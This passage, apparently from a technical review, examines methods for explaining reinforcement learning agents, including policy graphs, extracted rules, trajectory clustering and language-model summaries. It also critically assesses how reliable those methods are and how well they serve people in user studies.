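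### Explaining more or being right more often

Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues measure interpretability as the share of time the agent spends in nodes with an attributed intention. They measure reliability as the average probability of fulfilment in those nodes. If the agent in the example spends 25 per cent of its time in Away, 20 per cent in Hatch and 55 per cent in Empty, the threshold has this effect:

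| Threshold | Nodes with an intention | Interpretability | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Away, Hatch | 45% | 87% |
| 0.8 | Hatch | 20% | 98% |

A lower threshold explains more of the agent's behaviour but produces more explanations that turn out to be wrong. Proposing more desires can also raise interpretability.

The researchers tested desires to serve soup, to start filling an empty pot and to add onions to a partly filled one. With a threshold of 0.5, one agent in the divided kitchen had an attributed intention 77 per cent of the time, with a reliability of 91 per cent. In a simpler kitchen, agents that specialised in serving had one only 15 per cent of the time, because they appeared idle for most of the game, but the intentions they did have were still very reliable. Partners who couldn't reach the pot or hatch had no explainable behaviour at all, because the list of desires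 omitted passing things over the counter.

Reliability in this sense is calculated from the graph, not from how often the agent did what the graph predicted. It can therefore be wrong when a node merges states with different futures, as happened when we grouped the fetching agent's states by position.

The cut-off also affects the result more than its size suggests. If the agent in the three-node example always picked up another soup after reaching Empty, it would eventually serve one from any node, and all three probabilities would be 1. No action could then raise the probability, so "Why did you do that?" would have no useful answer. The same problem should arise in Overcooked, where most agents keep cooking until the game ends, but the cut-off hides it by removing long paths. In the simpler kitchen, the uncertainty about the agent's next action and node averages about two bits, so a typical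 path becomes about four times less likely with each move. After seven moves, its probability is below 0.0001. The calculation therefore covers only about six or seven moves on typical paths, though more where the agent's behaviour is more regular. A different cut-off could give the same agent more or fewer intentions.

Plotting the probabilities over a game can help find faults. In one game in the divided kitchen, an agent had no attributed intention between about moves 200 and 280. Both pots contained finished soup, and its partner wasn't passing it a dish. Later, the agent stood near the hatch with soup in its hands but kept trying to pick up an onion from the counter. This situation was not in the graph, and the researchers suspect that the agent had never met it in training.

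### Does a high probability amount to an intention?

The method uses only recorded behaviour, so an attributed intention describes what usually happens next and does not directly describe what the agent represents or wants. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues accept that such attributions may not be formally correct, but defend them as practical because people routinely explain behaviour this way. They argue that checking an attribution against many recorded moves is safer than relying on an observer's impression.

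In the paper's control experiment, an agent that chose every action at random also had attributed intentions with high reliability, in positions where random moves were likely to fulfil a desire. The agent spent less than 0.1 per cent of its time in these positions, so the interpretability score does distinguish it from a trained agent. But in those positions the definition credits an agent that has no goals with an intention, because it depends only on how likely the desire is to be fulfilled.

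The measure can't distinguish a goal from a side effect either. If a robot always drains its battery while delivering parts, a person could propose "drain the battery" as a desire, and the graph would support it as strongly as "deliver the part". Someone could tell the two apart by giving the robot a way to deliver without using the battery. Similarly, an agent committed to serving soup should look for another route when something blocks the usual one. The recorded probabilities may not include such cases, and the researchers say that counterfactual questions need a causal model, which policy graphs don't provide.

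The regularity may be enough to predict an agent in familiar conditions. If the agent has a 90 per cent chance of serving the soup, a person who shares a kitchen with it can use that information without knowing why the agent does so. Calling the regularity an "intention" becomes risky when the person expects the agent to pursue the same goal in a new situation.

### Turning explanations into rules that act

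Hayes and Shah's procedure has trouble with large or varied records. Terra, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) note in *Textual Explanations and Their Evaluations for Reinforcement Learning Policy* that the computation required by the Quine–McCluskey algorithm grows as 3ⁿ/n for n yes-or-no predicates, which is about 5,900 for ten predicates and 174 million for twenty. In their comparison, the procedure also started from every combination of predicate values in which the agent had ever taken the action. If an agent has gone left at least once in every combination, the shortest answer to "When do you go left?" is an uninformative "always".

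Their alternative gives up complete coverage to get a useful answer:

1. A language model translates the person's question into a database query, which selects the relevant recorded states. It doesn't write the explanation.
2. Predicates convert each feature into levels such as low, medium and high. An expert can set the boundaries, or a small decision tree can find values that separate the agent's actions.
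3. The k-means algorithm clusters the converted states.
4. In each cluster, the method keeps the most common combinations until they cover a chosen share of the states, such as 70 per cent.
5. Any level that all the remaining combinations share becomes part of the cluster's description. A template joins the descriptions with "or".

Suppose a cluster has 100 states. Speed is low and height is high in 50 of them, speed is low and height is medium in 30, and both are high in 20. The two most common combinations cover 80 states, which passes the 70 per cent threshold, so the description is "speed is low" and leaves out the 20 states where speed is high.

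To test the explanations, Terra and colleagues turn each description into a rule for the action it explains. The rule's weight is the share of matching states in which the agent took that action. If several rules match a state, they choose the action with the highest total weight. If no rule matches, they use the action with the nearest description. They then count the descriptions, the duplicates that appear under more than one action, and the states that no description covers. They also compare the rules' actions with the agent's, and finally use the rules to choose actions in the environment.

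They recorded about 10,000 moves in each of three standard environments and in a simulation of mobile phone antennas, where an agent tilts each antenna up or down to improve the signal. When each feature had only two levels, Hayes and Shah's procedure produced no explanation for CartPole or MountainCar, because every combination of levels had occurred. In LunarLander, it needed an average of 57 descriptions, compared with 24 for the new method. The shorter explanations weren't more faithful, though. The new method's rules matched the agent 41.4 per cent of the time, compared with 42.8 per cent for Hayes and Shah's.

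Across all four environments, increasing the number of levels from two to five raised the new method's match with the agent from 74.7 to 80.2 per cent and the average number of descriptions from 15 to 20. The match figures may be too high, since the researchers tested the rules on the same recorded moves they had used to write them.

Matching most of an agent's moves doesn't guarantee similar results. In CartPole, the two-level rules matched 73 per cent of moves on average but earned only 17 per cent of the highest score in the tests. The researchers explain that a few wrong moves at critical moments can ruin a game. In MountainCar, five-level rules matched about 92 per cent of moves and reached the goal in some games.

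In the antenna simulation, the rules that matched the agent best earned less than those that matched it worst:

| Rules | Levels | Moves matched | Average reward per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hayes and Shah | 2 | 72.0% | 0.527 |
| Terra and colleagues, adjusted to reduce duplicates | 2 | 70.4% | 0.544 |
| Terra and colleagues, adjusted to match the agent | 6 | 80.2% | 0.505 |
| Original agent | – | – | 0.554 |

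An operator who wants to replace the agent with readable rules would choose the second row, which loses only 2 per cent of the reward. Someone who wants to know how the agent behaves would do better with the third, although one move in five still differs from the agent's. Terra and colleagues give no score for leaving the antennas alone, so it is hard to tell how much of the reward in any row comes from choosing the right tilt.

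## Can clustering whole trajectories reveal distinct strategies and rare behaviour?

Policy graphs and rules describe an agent one move at a time, using moves from every recorded game. On the four-by-three board, the graph by rows mixed the agent's two routes, one up the left side and one along the bottom. Sorting the games into groups before drawing the graph keeps the routes separate. The ten games fall into two groups of five, and the games within each group are identical.

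Methods that cluster whole runs turn each run into a fixed-length list of numbers, choose a distance between lists, group the runs that are close together, and describe each group in terms a person can read. The choice of numbers largely determines which strategies the later steps can find. If we only count the agent's actions on the board, the two strategies merge, because both routes consist of two moves up and three moves right. Counting how often each action comes before another separates them. The left-hand route has no pairs of moves in which a move right comes before a move up, while the bottom route has four.

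### Four strategies in a StarCraft battle

Sequeira, Elenius and colleagues (2022), in *A Framework for Understanding and Visualizing Strategies of RL Agents*, clustered runs from combat scenarios in the strategy game StarCraft II. The agent has 250 steps to destroy an enemy command centre. The direct route may be blocked, and the agent can first capture either of two other buildings. One type of building, the Starport, provides aircraft that the enemy can't shoot down. Three agents each played 1,000 games from random starting conditions: an expert agent that followed six hand-written rules, a trained neural network, and an agent that acted at random.

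A program described each step with 51 features. Of these, 25 concern the situation, such as whether the enemy has a Starport, and 26 concern the agent's behaviour, such as whether its ground units are advancing on the command centre. For each situation feature, the researchers added up its values over the run, with a discount factor of 0.99 that gives early steps more weight. For behaviour they recorded order. Given two features u and v, they took every pair of times at which u was true at time l and v was true at a later time m, and averaged

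e^−(m − l)

over those pairs. A pair one step apart contributes 0.37, while a pair ten steps apart contributes only 0.00005, so the average mainly reflects which actions follow each other closely.

Sequeira and colleagues used 900 runs from each agent. Their clustering method starts with every run on its own and repeatedly joins the two closest clusters. They tried stopping at every number of clusters from two to ten and chose the number with the best Caliński–Harabasz score, which compares the separation between clusters with the spread inside them. This gave four clusters for the expert and four for the trained agent. They then watched replays to see what each cluster contained:

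| Agent | Runs | Typical behaviour | Command centre destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 245 | Attacks another building when the route is blocked and there is no Starport; usually loses all its units | 40% |
| Expert | 224 | Stays still, or captures one building and then stays still | – |
| Expert | 224 | Attacks the command centre directly when the route is clear | 72% |
| Expert | 207 | Captures the Starport, then attacks with aircraft | 100% |
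| Trained | 535 | Tries to capture a building, then wanders and avoids the enemy | – |
| Trained | 158 | Captures the Starport, then attacks with aircraft | 70% |
| Trained | 2 | Not interpreted | – |
| Trained | 205 | Loses all its units while attacking another building | – |

The trained agent destroyed the command centre in 13 per cent of its games. The Starport cluster accounts for about 111 wins in 900 runs, or 12 per cent, so nearly all the agent's wins came from one strategy. The clusters show that the agent usually wins once it has aircraft, although the overall success rate alone would suggest that it is weak everywhere.

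To describe the clusters, Sequeira and colleagues searched for formulas in temporal logic, a language for statements about the order of events. They used two templates. One has the form "at some point C is true, and the agent then does A for d steps", and the other "the agent does A until G is true". A trained agent rarely does anything without exception, so a formula can require A only for a share of the time, such as 90 per cent. They scored each formula by

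p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q)),

where p is the share of the cluster's runs that fit the formula and q is the share of the random agent's runs that fit it. They rejected any formula that fitted the random agent better. In the expert's Starport cluster, every run fits "the agent has aircraft, and they then target the command centre for 60 steps", and none of the random agent's runs do.

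Behaviour that is unlikely to happen by chance can score highly even if it isn't typical of the cluster. One of the highest-scoring formulas for the expert's first cluster, in which ground units attack enemy reinforcements when the two forces are evenly matched, fits only 3 per cent of the runs, so a reader needs p as well as the score. The score also depends heavily on events that never occurred in the random agent's runs. The published figures imply that the program replaced a q of zero with 10⁻¹⁰. A formula that fits half the cluster then scores 10.8, but would score only 2.8 if one random run in 1,000 fitted it.

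The formulas for the expert agree well with its hand-written rules, and most methods in this area have not been tested this strongly. However, the researchers used those same rules when choosing the features, which made the test easier. The situation features also affect the clustering directly, so two runs can end up in different clusters because the agent faced different scenarios, even if it acted the same way in both. Sequeira and colleagues suggest that the best number of clusters is a good guide to how many strategies an agent has. Clustering the random agent's runs would test this, since that agent has no strategy.

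### Cutting runs into segments

A long run may contain several behaviours, and clustering it as a unit mixes them. *Discovering Behavioral Modes in Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies Using Trajectory Clustering* (Remman and Lekkas, 2024) clusters pieces of runs instead. Remman and Lekkas trained an agent on a version of Mountain Car in which the car can accelerate by any amount up to a limit. The reward was 100 at the goal and −1 for every other step. They started the car from 100 combinations of position and velocity and recorded the 64 activations in the network's second-to-last layer at each step, so each run became a path through the space of activations.

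PaCMAP, a method designed to preserve both small-scale and large-scale structure, reduced the 64 dimensions to 13. An algorithm called TRACLUS then cut each path where its direction changed sharply and grouped segments that were close together and pointed the same way. This procedure gave 42 clusters with PaCMAP and 17 without it. The agent and its runs were the same in both cases, so neither figure can be taken as the number of behaviours the agent has.

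Remman and Lekkas examined states where the car has barely enough energy to reach the goal directly. In one run, the agent accelerated right as if to climb the hill, then turned back to gain more speed. Forcing it to accelerate left on its first step raised the total reward from 17 to 22, which means it arrived five steps sooner. From another starting state, forcing it to accelerate right for three steps raised the reward from 37 to 41.

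These experiments go further than observing clusters by showing that better actions were available. Repeating them would give the same numbers, since the environment and the agent's chosen actions were deterministic. But the researchers tested only one starting state in each region, and chose both regions using their knowledge of how the car gains energy. They acknowledge that in such a simple environment, this knowledge alone could have revealed the mistakes. To show that clustering helps, someone would have to compare the mistakes it uncovers with those a person finds without it.

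In *Behaviour Discovery and Attribution for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Rishav, Nath and colleagues (2025) found segments in stored runs of partly trained agents, without further access to the environment. Their network takes a sequence of up to 60 states and actions, assigns each step a code from a learned codebook, and uses the codes to predict future states. Zhang and colleagues' network similarly assigns codes to screens. The codebook used by Rishav, Nath and colleagues has 16 entries for a small grid world and 128 for Seaquest and HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner.

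A single behaviour may use several codes, so the researchers grouped the codes as well. They drew a graph with an edge weight between codes i and j of

w_ij = (frequency of moves from i to j) + λ‖c_i − c_j‖²,

where c_i and c_j are the codebook entries. They then divided the graph so that codes with high weights between them stayed together. The aim was to group codes that are similar or often follow each other, but the printed formula gives a higher weight to codes that are further apart. With λ = 0.4 and equal frequencies of 0.1, two codes at a squared distance of 0.1 get a weight of 0.14, while two at a squared distance of 2 get 0.9. Either the formula contains a printing error or the program grouped dissimilar codes.

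The method found 12 behaviours in the grid world and 10 in each of the other environments. Some have clear descriptions, such as crossing lava in the grid world, or moving left and filling the oxygen tank in Seaquest, but others are vague. Seven of the 12 grid-world labels refer to some kind of exploration or a "transition stage". Rishav and colleagues attribute the exploration clusters to the agents' incomplete training, and say that the meaning of some clusters is hard to verify by eye. Because they also adjusted λ until people could interpret the clusters, the readable labels show that the data can be divided in a readable way, but don't show that this division fits the data better than others.

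To explain a new action, they trained a separate imitator on the segments in each cluster and chose the cluster whose imitator predicted the closest action. They describe the results as highly accurate, but support this with selected examples instead of an error rate.

### Strategies that belong to a team

Two teams can earn the same reward in different ways. In *Beyond Rewards* (2022), Omidshafiei, Kapishnikov and colleagues trained three agents to climb any of three hills, and repeated the training 50 times. Two of these runs had similar total rewards, but two of the three agents went to different hills.

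MOHBA gives each run one code for the team and another for each agent. It learns the codes by reconstructing each agent's actions from the current state and that agent's code. Another term in the training objective links the two levels by keeping each agent's code close to the one predicted from the team's code.

A game for two agents shows why it matters to cluster the team's behaviour as well as each agent's. Each agent can go to region A or region B, and both earn a reward if each is in a region and at least one is in A. Across 20,000 trajectories from 50 training runs, each agent had two behaviours, going to A and going to B. Clustering the agents separately would suggest four combinations, but MOHBA found three clusters for the team because the agents hadn't learned to go to B together.

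Omidshafiei and colleagues compared MOHBA with a network that had a code for the team but none for individual agents. MOHBA predicted actions with much less error, 1.3 compared with 6.9 in the hill-climbing task and 2.4 compared with 5.0 in the two-agent game. The two methods' clusters were about equally compact. The average distance from a cluster's mean run was 0.17 for MOHBA and 0.18 for the other network in the hill-climbing task, and 0.16 for both in the two-agent game. The separate agent codes therefore improved the description of individual agents more than the grouping of runs.

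They also tested the method on OpenAI's hide-and-seek agents, using four versions saved at different stages of training. OpenAI had labelled these "running and chasing", "fort building", "ramp use" and "ramp defense". The researchers recorded 100 runs from each version, mixed them together and trained MOHBA without the labels. The clusters corresponded well to the labels, although the paper shows this in a figure and gives no measure of agreement. Each label applies to a version of the agents, not to a single game, so a "ramp use" run needn't involve a ramp. The result shows that the method can distinguish stages of training, but is weaker evidence that the method can recognise what happened in a particular game.

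Comparisons like this can include very different kinds of agents. In an early-stage study, *Exploring Agent Behaviors in Network Security through Trajectory Clustering*, Lukas and Garcia (2024) compared three simulated attackers that had to find and steal data from a computer network. Two learned by Q-learning, and the third used the language model GPT-3.5 without extra training. They recorded 500 episodes for each agent and represented every step by its action, its reward, the total reward still to come, and how much the attacker knew and controlled before and after. They then plotted all the steps on a plane with UMAP, another method for reducing dimensions.

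On this map, the language model's steps looked more like the basic Q-learning agent's than like those of the other Q-learning agent, which used general concepts instead of specific network addresses. Simple counts of actions were more informative about what went wrong. The agent with general concepts often searched for data on its first move, before it controlled the computer it was trying to search. In the episodes it won, it searched nearly seven times on average, although once is enough. Lukas and Garcia mapped single steps and say the method should be extended to sequences. The map can show that two agents take similar steps, but not whether they combine them into the same strategy. It also includes the reward still to come, which pulls steps from successful episodes together, whatever the agents did in them.

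### Which labels survived a reproduction?

People can easily accept a cluster label after watching a few examples, so independent attempts to find the same clusters are valuable. In *Explaining RL Decisions with Trajectories*, Deshmukh and colleagues (2023) clustered the runs an agent had learned from, rather than the agent's own runs. They then retrained the agent several times, leaving out a different cluster each time. If leaving out a cluster changed the agent's action in a state, that cluster could help explain the action.

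Abdel Sadek, Nulli and colleagues (2024), in *'Explaining RL Decisions with Trajectories'*, a reproducibility study named after the original, repeated this work and added two games, Breakout and Q*bert. They checked whether leaving out a cluster ever raised the agent's estimate of the value of its starting state, which the original claim rules out, and whether the clusters had recognisable meanings:

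| Environment | Value estimate never rose | Cluster labels |
|---|---|---|
| Grid world | Confirmed | 3 of 3 confirmed |
| Seaquest | Confirmed | 1 of 3 confirmed |
| HalfCheetah | Rose for 7 of 10 clusters | None found |
| Breakout | Confirmed | None found |
| Q*bert | Rose for 2 of 5 clusters | None found |

In the grid world, the three labels were reaching the goal in the top right-hand corner, travelling to the goal from the middle, and falling into lava. Abdel Sadek and colleagues wrote a test for each label and looked for clusters in which more than 90 per cent of runs passed. This is better than judging by eye, but the clusters were small, with 60 runs divided among ten. If half of all runs passed a test, all the runs in a random group of six would pass once in 64 tries, and the chance of finding at least one such group among ten would be about one in seven. Such coincidences are less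 likely in a larger sample, and the same three labels reappeared with 250 runs.

They also reappeared when the researchers replaced XMeans, a version of k-means that sets the number of clusters automatically, with DBSCAN, which finds dense regions of any shape. DBSCAN produced eight clusters instead of ten. With 60 runs, all the runs in a cluster had the same length under both algorithms, but this was no longer true with 250. Someone who saw only the smaller sample could have mistaken run length for part of each strategy.

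In Seaquest, the label "filling oxygen" clearly matched one cluster, but Abdel Sadek and colleagues found no clear match for fighting at the surface, and submarine explosions overlapped with other behaviours. This doesn't prove the original labels wrong, because the two experiments differed. The original Seaquest code was unavailable, so the researchers wrote their own. They also used a newer version of the game, trained the agent only briefly, and stopped the experiments on Breakout and Q*bert early.

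Refuelling is the one Seaquest behaviour that recurs across very different methods. Zahavy and colleagues saw it in their map of a DQN's activations, Rishav and colleagues found it with a codebook, and it appeared again in this reproduction. It is also unusually easy to recognise, since the submarine has to be at the surface while the oxygen bar fills. Agreement between methods is good evidence for a behaviour this distinct, but it doesn't make the methods' subtler labels more reliable.

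### How many runs does rare behaviour take?

Suppose an agent does something dangerous in 1 per cent of its episodes. If the episodes are independent, the chance of missing it in n episodes is 0.99ⁿ. This falls below 5 per cent at n = 299, because 0.99²⁹⁸ is just above 0.05 and 0.99²⁹⁹ just below. One example may be enough to alert a person, but it isn't a cluster. The table gives the number of episodes needed for a 95 per cent chance of recording at least one example, and at least five:

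| Share of episodes with the behaviour | At least one | At least five |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | about 90 |
| 1% | 299 | about 910 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | about 9,150 |

A behaviour that occurs in 1 per cent of games will almost certainly appear in the 900 StarCraft runs, but one that occurs in 0.1 per cent has only a 59 per cent chance of appearing. Choosing the starting states, as Remman and Lekkas did, can expose behaviour that ordinary play would rarely reach, but the number of examples then no longer indicates how often the behaviour occurs in normal use.

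A large number of runs can also be misleading when they aren't independent. Omidshafiei and colleagues had 25,000 runs in the hill-climbing task, but these came from only 50 training runs. If a strategy emerges in one training run out of 100, there is a 39 per cent chance that it appears anywhere in the data, and recording more runs from the same 50 would not raise that chance.

Cutting runs into segments makes a brief behaviour an even smaller part of the data. Abdel Sadek and colleagues cut 717 Seaquest runs into about 24,000 segments, or about 33 per run. A behaviour that lasts for one segment in 1 per cent of runs would make up about seven of those 24,000 segments.

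### How clustering loses a small group

Even when the record contains enough examples of a rare behaviour, k-means may not give them their own cluster. It is designed to minimise the total squared distance between points and the centres of their clusters. A large group contributes many distances to this total, so splitting it in two can reduce the total more than separating a small, distant group.

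For example, suppose an agent waits before acting. In 990 games the waiting times are spread evenly between 0 and 10 seconds, and in ten games the agent waits for 15 seconds. The table compares giving the ten rare games their own cluster with leaving them in a cluster of ordinary games. In each case, the other clusters divide the ordinary games into equal ranges.

| Number of clusters | Total squared distance, rare games separate | Total squared distance, rare games absorbed |
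|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8,250 | 2,614 |
| 3 | 2,063 | 1,348 |
| 4 | 917 | 891 |
| 5 | 516 | 673 |

With two, three or four clusters, the best solution groups the rare games with ordinary ones. With five, it separates the rare games but also splits the ordinary games into four ranges that don't correspond to any change in behaviour. A person looking at the five clusters would have to work out that four of them show the same strategy.

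Choosing the number of clusters by a score doesn't solve this. For two clusters, the Caliński–Harabasz score (higher is better) is about 120 if we separate the ten rare games, and about 2,530 if we cut the ordinary games in half and add the rare ones to the upper half, which hides the unusual behaviour.

Density methods such as DBSCAN start a cluster only around a point that has enough neighbours within a chosen distance, and mark isolated points as noise instead of assigning them to a cluster. If the minimum is five, the ten games at 15 seconds form a cluster, but if it is 20, all ten become noise. A person can look through the noise for unusual behaviour, although some of it will be meaningless variation.

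Remman and Lekkas set the minimum number of neighbours in TRACLUS to the average across segments. A behaviour whose segments all have fewer neighbours than average therefore can't form its own cluster, and can only join the edge of a larger one or become noise. Many segments did become noise, so the researchers assigned each of them to the nearest cluster. Every segment then has a colour in the plot, but a rare behaviour treated as noise would get the label of a common one. Zahavy and colleagues' 0.1 cut-off has a similar effect on rare moves between clusters.

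Clustering the trained StarCraft agent's 900 runs put two of them in a cluster of their own. Sequeira and colleagues declined to describe a common behaviour from so few examples. Two runs in 900 are consistent with a true frequency from about one in 3,700 to one in 125, and the two runs could be unusual for different reasons. Still, the clustering reduced the search from 900 replays to two, which a person can watch in full.

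## Do grouped summaries tell people more than selected examples do?

Clustering separated two of the trained StarCraft agent's 900 runs from the rest, which shows how rare they are, but someone would have to watch the replays to learn what happened in them. A summary needs both groups and examples to show how rare a behavior is and what it involves.

### What counting adds and what clips keep

In *From Actions to Words*, Admoni, Hallak and colleagues (2026) used HIGHLIGHTS to make 20-clip summaries from 300 games. One of their agents took about 20 steps per game, or about 6,000 steps in 300 games. Even if each clip includes five steps on either side of the important moment, the summary shows only 220 steps, less than 4 per cent of the total.

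Those steps are also a biased sample, because HIGHLIGHTS selects moments when a wrong action would greatly reduce the agent's reward. The share of clips that show a behaviour therefore doesn't indicate how often the agent does it. Choosing at random would remove this bias, but a small sample could still miss some behaviours. A behaviour that occurs in one game in ten has a 12 per cent chance of being absent from 20 randomly chosen games.

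A graph built from every step shows how often the agent is in each situation and how many of the recorded steps a statement about it covers. For the delivery robot, "it charges when the battery is low" applies to 20 of the 100 recorded moves and is correct for 14 of them. A graph can also show loops and branches that don't fit in a clip. The fetching agent repeats itself every six moves, so a five-move clip is too short to show the repetition, but even the two-node graph shows a loop because it has an arrow in each direction.

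Clips keep the exact timing, which the two-node graph of the fetching agent loses. A clip also shows a real event that someone can check, while a path through a graph may never have happened. Clips also contain details that nobody thought to turn into a feature, so a viewer might notice the Seaquest agent shooting at divers even if no predicate mentioned divers.

Whether these differences help people depends on the summary's purpose. People may prefer a summary without learning more from it, and someone who can predict an agent's next action may still misjudge its weaknesses. Studies often mix these outcomes, and direct comparisons of grouped summaries with clips are hard to find.

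### Judging weaknesses from clips

In the game Frogger, a frog has to cross a busy road and then a river by jumping between logs. Sequeira and Gervasio (2019), in *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, trained three agents with different limitations. The "optimized" agent played best. The "high-vision" agent saw cars from further away and crossed the road more cautiously. The "fear-water" agent received such a large penalty for drowning that it never got across the river.

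The researchers analysed answers from 77 people who watched clips of all three agents, which they believed were human players. They had to mark where each player spent most of its time and where it needed more practice. The researchers tested 11 ways of choosing the clips, most of which gave four clips of about five seconds each. They then compared the answers about practice with where each agent had died, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (as different as possible):

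| Clips shown | Optimized | High-vision | Fear-water |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare situations | 0.00 | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| Situations with high and low values | 0.47 | 0.03 | 0.66 |
| Common and rare situations | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.44 |
| One clip of each type | 0.36 | 0.15 | 0.61 |

Clips of rare situations showed viewers the first agent's weaknesses accurately but badly misled them about the second's. Showing one clip of each type led to poor judgements overall and left viewers the least confident. Sequeira and Gervasio conclude that no single selection method works for every agent. This is a serious problem for viewers of an unfamiliar agent, who can't tell whether the selection suits it.

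The scoring may partly explain the high numbers for the fear-water agent. This agent usually died when a car hit it near the middle strip of grass, because it wouldn't go into the river. A viewer who correctly said that it needed practice on the river would therefore have disagreed with the record of deaths. A table of deaths by region would mislead people in the same way. A policy graph with the regions as nodes would do better because it would also show that the agent never moves from the grass to the logs.

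Such a graph would answer the question about time directly, because the answer is the share of steps in each node. Clips of common situations didn't reliably give people this information. For the high-vision agent, people's answers about time differed from the record by 0.55. Sequeira and Gervasio suggest adding quantitative measures to the clips, but they didn't test this combination.

### Turning recorded play into prose

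SySLLM, a method from Admoni, Ben-Porat and Amir (2025), uses a language model to summarise many games in writing. They first described it for MiniGrid, a set of small grid worlds. In one of these, Unlock, the agent has to find a key and open a door.

1. Record 50 games.
2. Use a hand-written program to convert each observation and action into a phrase, such as "move forward". The observations include nearby objects and their positions relative to the agent.
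3. Put the phrases in order, with the game number and the reward so far.
4. Give this log to GPT-4 Turbo with a description of the task. Ask for recurring patterns, differences between games, figures such as the number of steps, and an estimate of how far the agent can see.
5. Generate ten summaries and convert each into a vector that represents its meaning. Rank them by their distance from the average vector and keep the fifth.

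The 2026 version also handles logs too long for the language model's input by summarising each part separately and then summarising the summaries. The researchers used this for Crafter, a survival game similar to Minecraft.

Step 5 selects a summary that is neither the most general nor the most specific of the ten, but it doesn't check the summary against the log. If most of the ten contain the same mistake, the chosen one probably does too.

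SySLLM combines information from many games, as a policy graph does, but it never assigns states to groups, which makes its statements hard to verify. According to one summary, an agent consistently turns towards the nearest key or door. To check this, someone would have to define "nearest", find all the recorded states with a key or door in view, and count how often the agent turned towards the nearest one. That amounts to building part of a policy graph. If the agent turned the right way in 150 of 200 such states, a graph would show 75 per cent, but a reader of the summary couldn't tell whether the rate was 75 or 99 per cent.

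Omissions are easier to notice in a policy graph than in a prose summary. The probabilities on the edges out of a node should add up to 1, so if someone has removed a rare move, a reader can see that the total is too low. Prose has no similar check, even when it leaves out what the agent does in a tenth of its games.

The example summary in the 2025 paper shows that these summaries can contain errors. It describes the agent's behaviour "across 70 episodes", although the researchers recorded 50. The number may come from the language model's prompt, which gives 70 as the maximum number of steps in a game. The summary also describes the agent as having a "limited perception range", but according to the paper, the agent can see every cell within a 180-degree view in front of it. The prompt suggested that the agent might see only part of the grid, which may have led to this inference.

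### Checking for invented behaviour

To test for such errors, Admoni and colleagues recruited graduate students who research reinforcement learning. Three of them watched a two-minute video of each agent and wrote summaries, following the same instructions as the language model. The researchers broke all the summaries into single claims and compared them, giving half a point for a partial match.

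On average, SySLLM's summaries covered 84 per cent of the experts' claims (recall). The experts also supported 84 per cent of SySLLM's claims (precision), either in their own summaries or when the researchers asked about the remaining claims. Scores for individual agents went as low as 69 per cent for recall and 77 per cent for precision, although the paper describes both as consistently above 80 per cent. In one case, all the experts rejected a claim that the agent frequently checks for walls.

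This is reasonable evidence that the summaries describe what a knowledgeable viewer would see, but weaker evidence that they describe all 50 games, because the experts saw only two minutes of play. They could reject a true claim about something missing from the video, or accept a claim that fits the video but not the other games. When a claim is precise enough, counting how often it holds in the full log would be a better test. The researchers did compare some claims with performance figures. For example, one summary gave 15 to 25 steps as the typical length of a successful game, and the measured average over all games was 20.25.

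### Prose against highlights

The user study compared SySLLM with HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, a version of HIGHLIGHTS that avoids near-identical clips. The researchers recruited 200 people online and kept the answers of 192. All the agents played Unlock. One had a wide view, one could see only a three-by-three area, and one acted at random.

In the first task, people watched two minutes of play by one of the two trained agents, then rated a written summary and a clip summary of it. The written summary scored higher on all eight measures, and 75.5 per cent of people preferred it. The average preference was 5.97 on a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant no preference and higher numbers favoured the written summary.

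People had just watched the agent for two minutes, which may have helped the text because more video added less than a written interpretation did. One of the eight measures was whether the summary provided insights that weren't apparent from the video. The result shows that people like having an explanation alongside a recording, but they might choose differently if they could have only one.

In the second task, people saw summaries, either written or made of clips, and matched each one to one of three 20-second videos. Both groups did better than chance, and their accuracy didn't differ statistically significantly for any of the three agents. With about 96 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a difference of 10 percentage points. The written summaries made people significantly more confident about the short-sighted agent but didn't detectably improve their accuracy.

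Clips might work better for this task if they were chosen with the other agents in mind. *I Don't Think So* (2021) points out that summaries made separately for each agent may show situations in which the agents behave alike, so they can miss the differences a person needs to see.

People's comments suggest one reason for the extra confidence. Several said the text explained why the agent acted the way it did, and one believed it had revealed "strategies and code that the agent is using", such as always turning right at a wall. However, the agent was a trained neural network, and the language model had access only to its observations, actions and rewards. The wall rule may describe the agent's behaviour well, but the study gives no evidence that the network contains such a rule.

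### The same behaviour as a chart and as an animation

*Toward Policy Explanations for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* reports a much larger difference in accuracy. The researchers used predicates to build a graph of how a team of search-and-rescue robots behaves, then looked for the most probable path from the start to the completion of all tasks. A standard shortest-path algorithm can find this path if the length of each edge is the negative logarithm of its probability. They displayed the path as a chart with a row for each robot and a column for each stage at which the team completed a task.

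Each of 116 people answered two questions with a chart and two with an animation of the most probable path. A typical question was which robots the team needs to remove an obstacle. People got an average of 1.8 out of 2 right with the chart and 0.9 with the animation. The published statistical test overstates its precision by treating the 464 answers as independent when each person gave four, but the difference is still too large to dismiss.

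However, the animation showed the same path as the chart, so the study compared two ways of presenting the same behaviour, not a summary with a selection of clips. Viewers could read in the chart which robots worked together, but had to notice this for themselves in the animation. Neither version showed how often the team took a different path. One example path has eight states, and so seven moves. If each move had a probability of 0.8, the team would follow the whole path only 21 per cent of the time.

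People's ratings barely reflected the difference in accuracy. They rated the chart significantly higher for completeness but not for any of the other six qualities. The animation's average ratings for understanding, reliability and trust were at least as high as the chart's, even though people answered only half as many questions correctly with the animation.

Grouped summaries can also make teamwork harder to see. In the later study by Boggess and colleagues, people did worse with one graph per robot than with a table of task assignments and a list of ordering rules converted from the Hasse diagrams. The researchers warn that each robot's most likely sequence of tasks may not be part of the team's most likely plan. Suppose that in 60 per cent of runs the first robot rescues a victim while the second fights a fire (30 per cent) or clears an obstacle (30 per cent). In the other 40 per cent,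 the second robot rescues the victim while the first fights the fire. Both graphs would highlight the rescue as the robot's most common task, although the robots never do it together.

Takagi, Tabalba and colleagues (2024), in *Abstracted Trajectory Visualization for Explainability in Reinforcement Learning*, compared clustered states with full animations of Atari games. Their program compressed the screens, grouped those close in both appearance and time, and drew a typical image of each group as a node. A slider also showed the images in order. Participants tried to match an animation to one of six agents' games, using either this interface or animations of all six.

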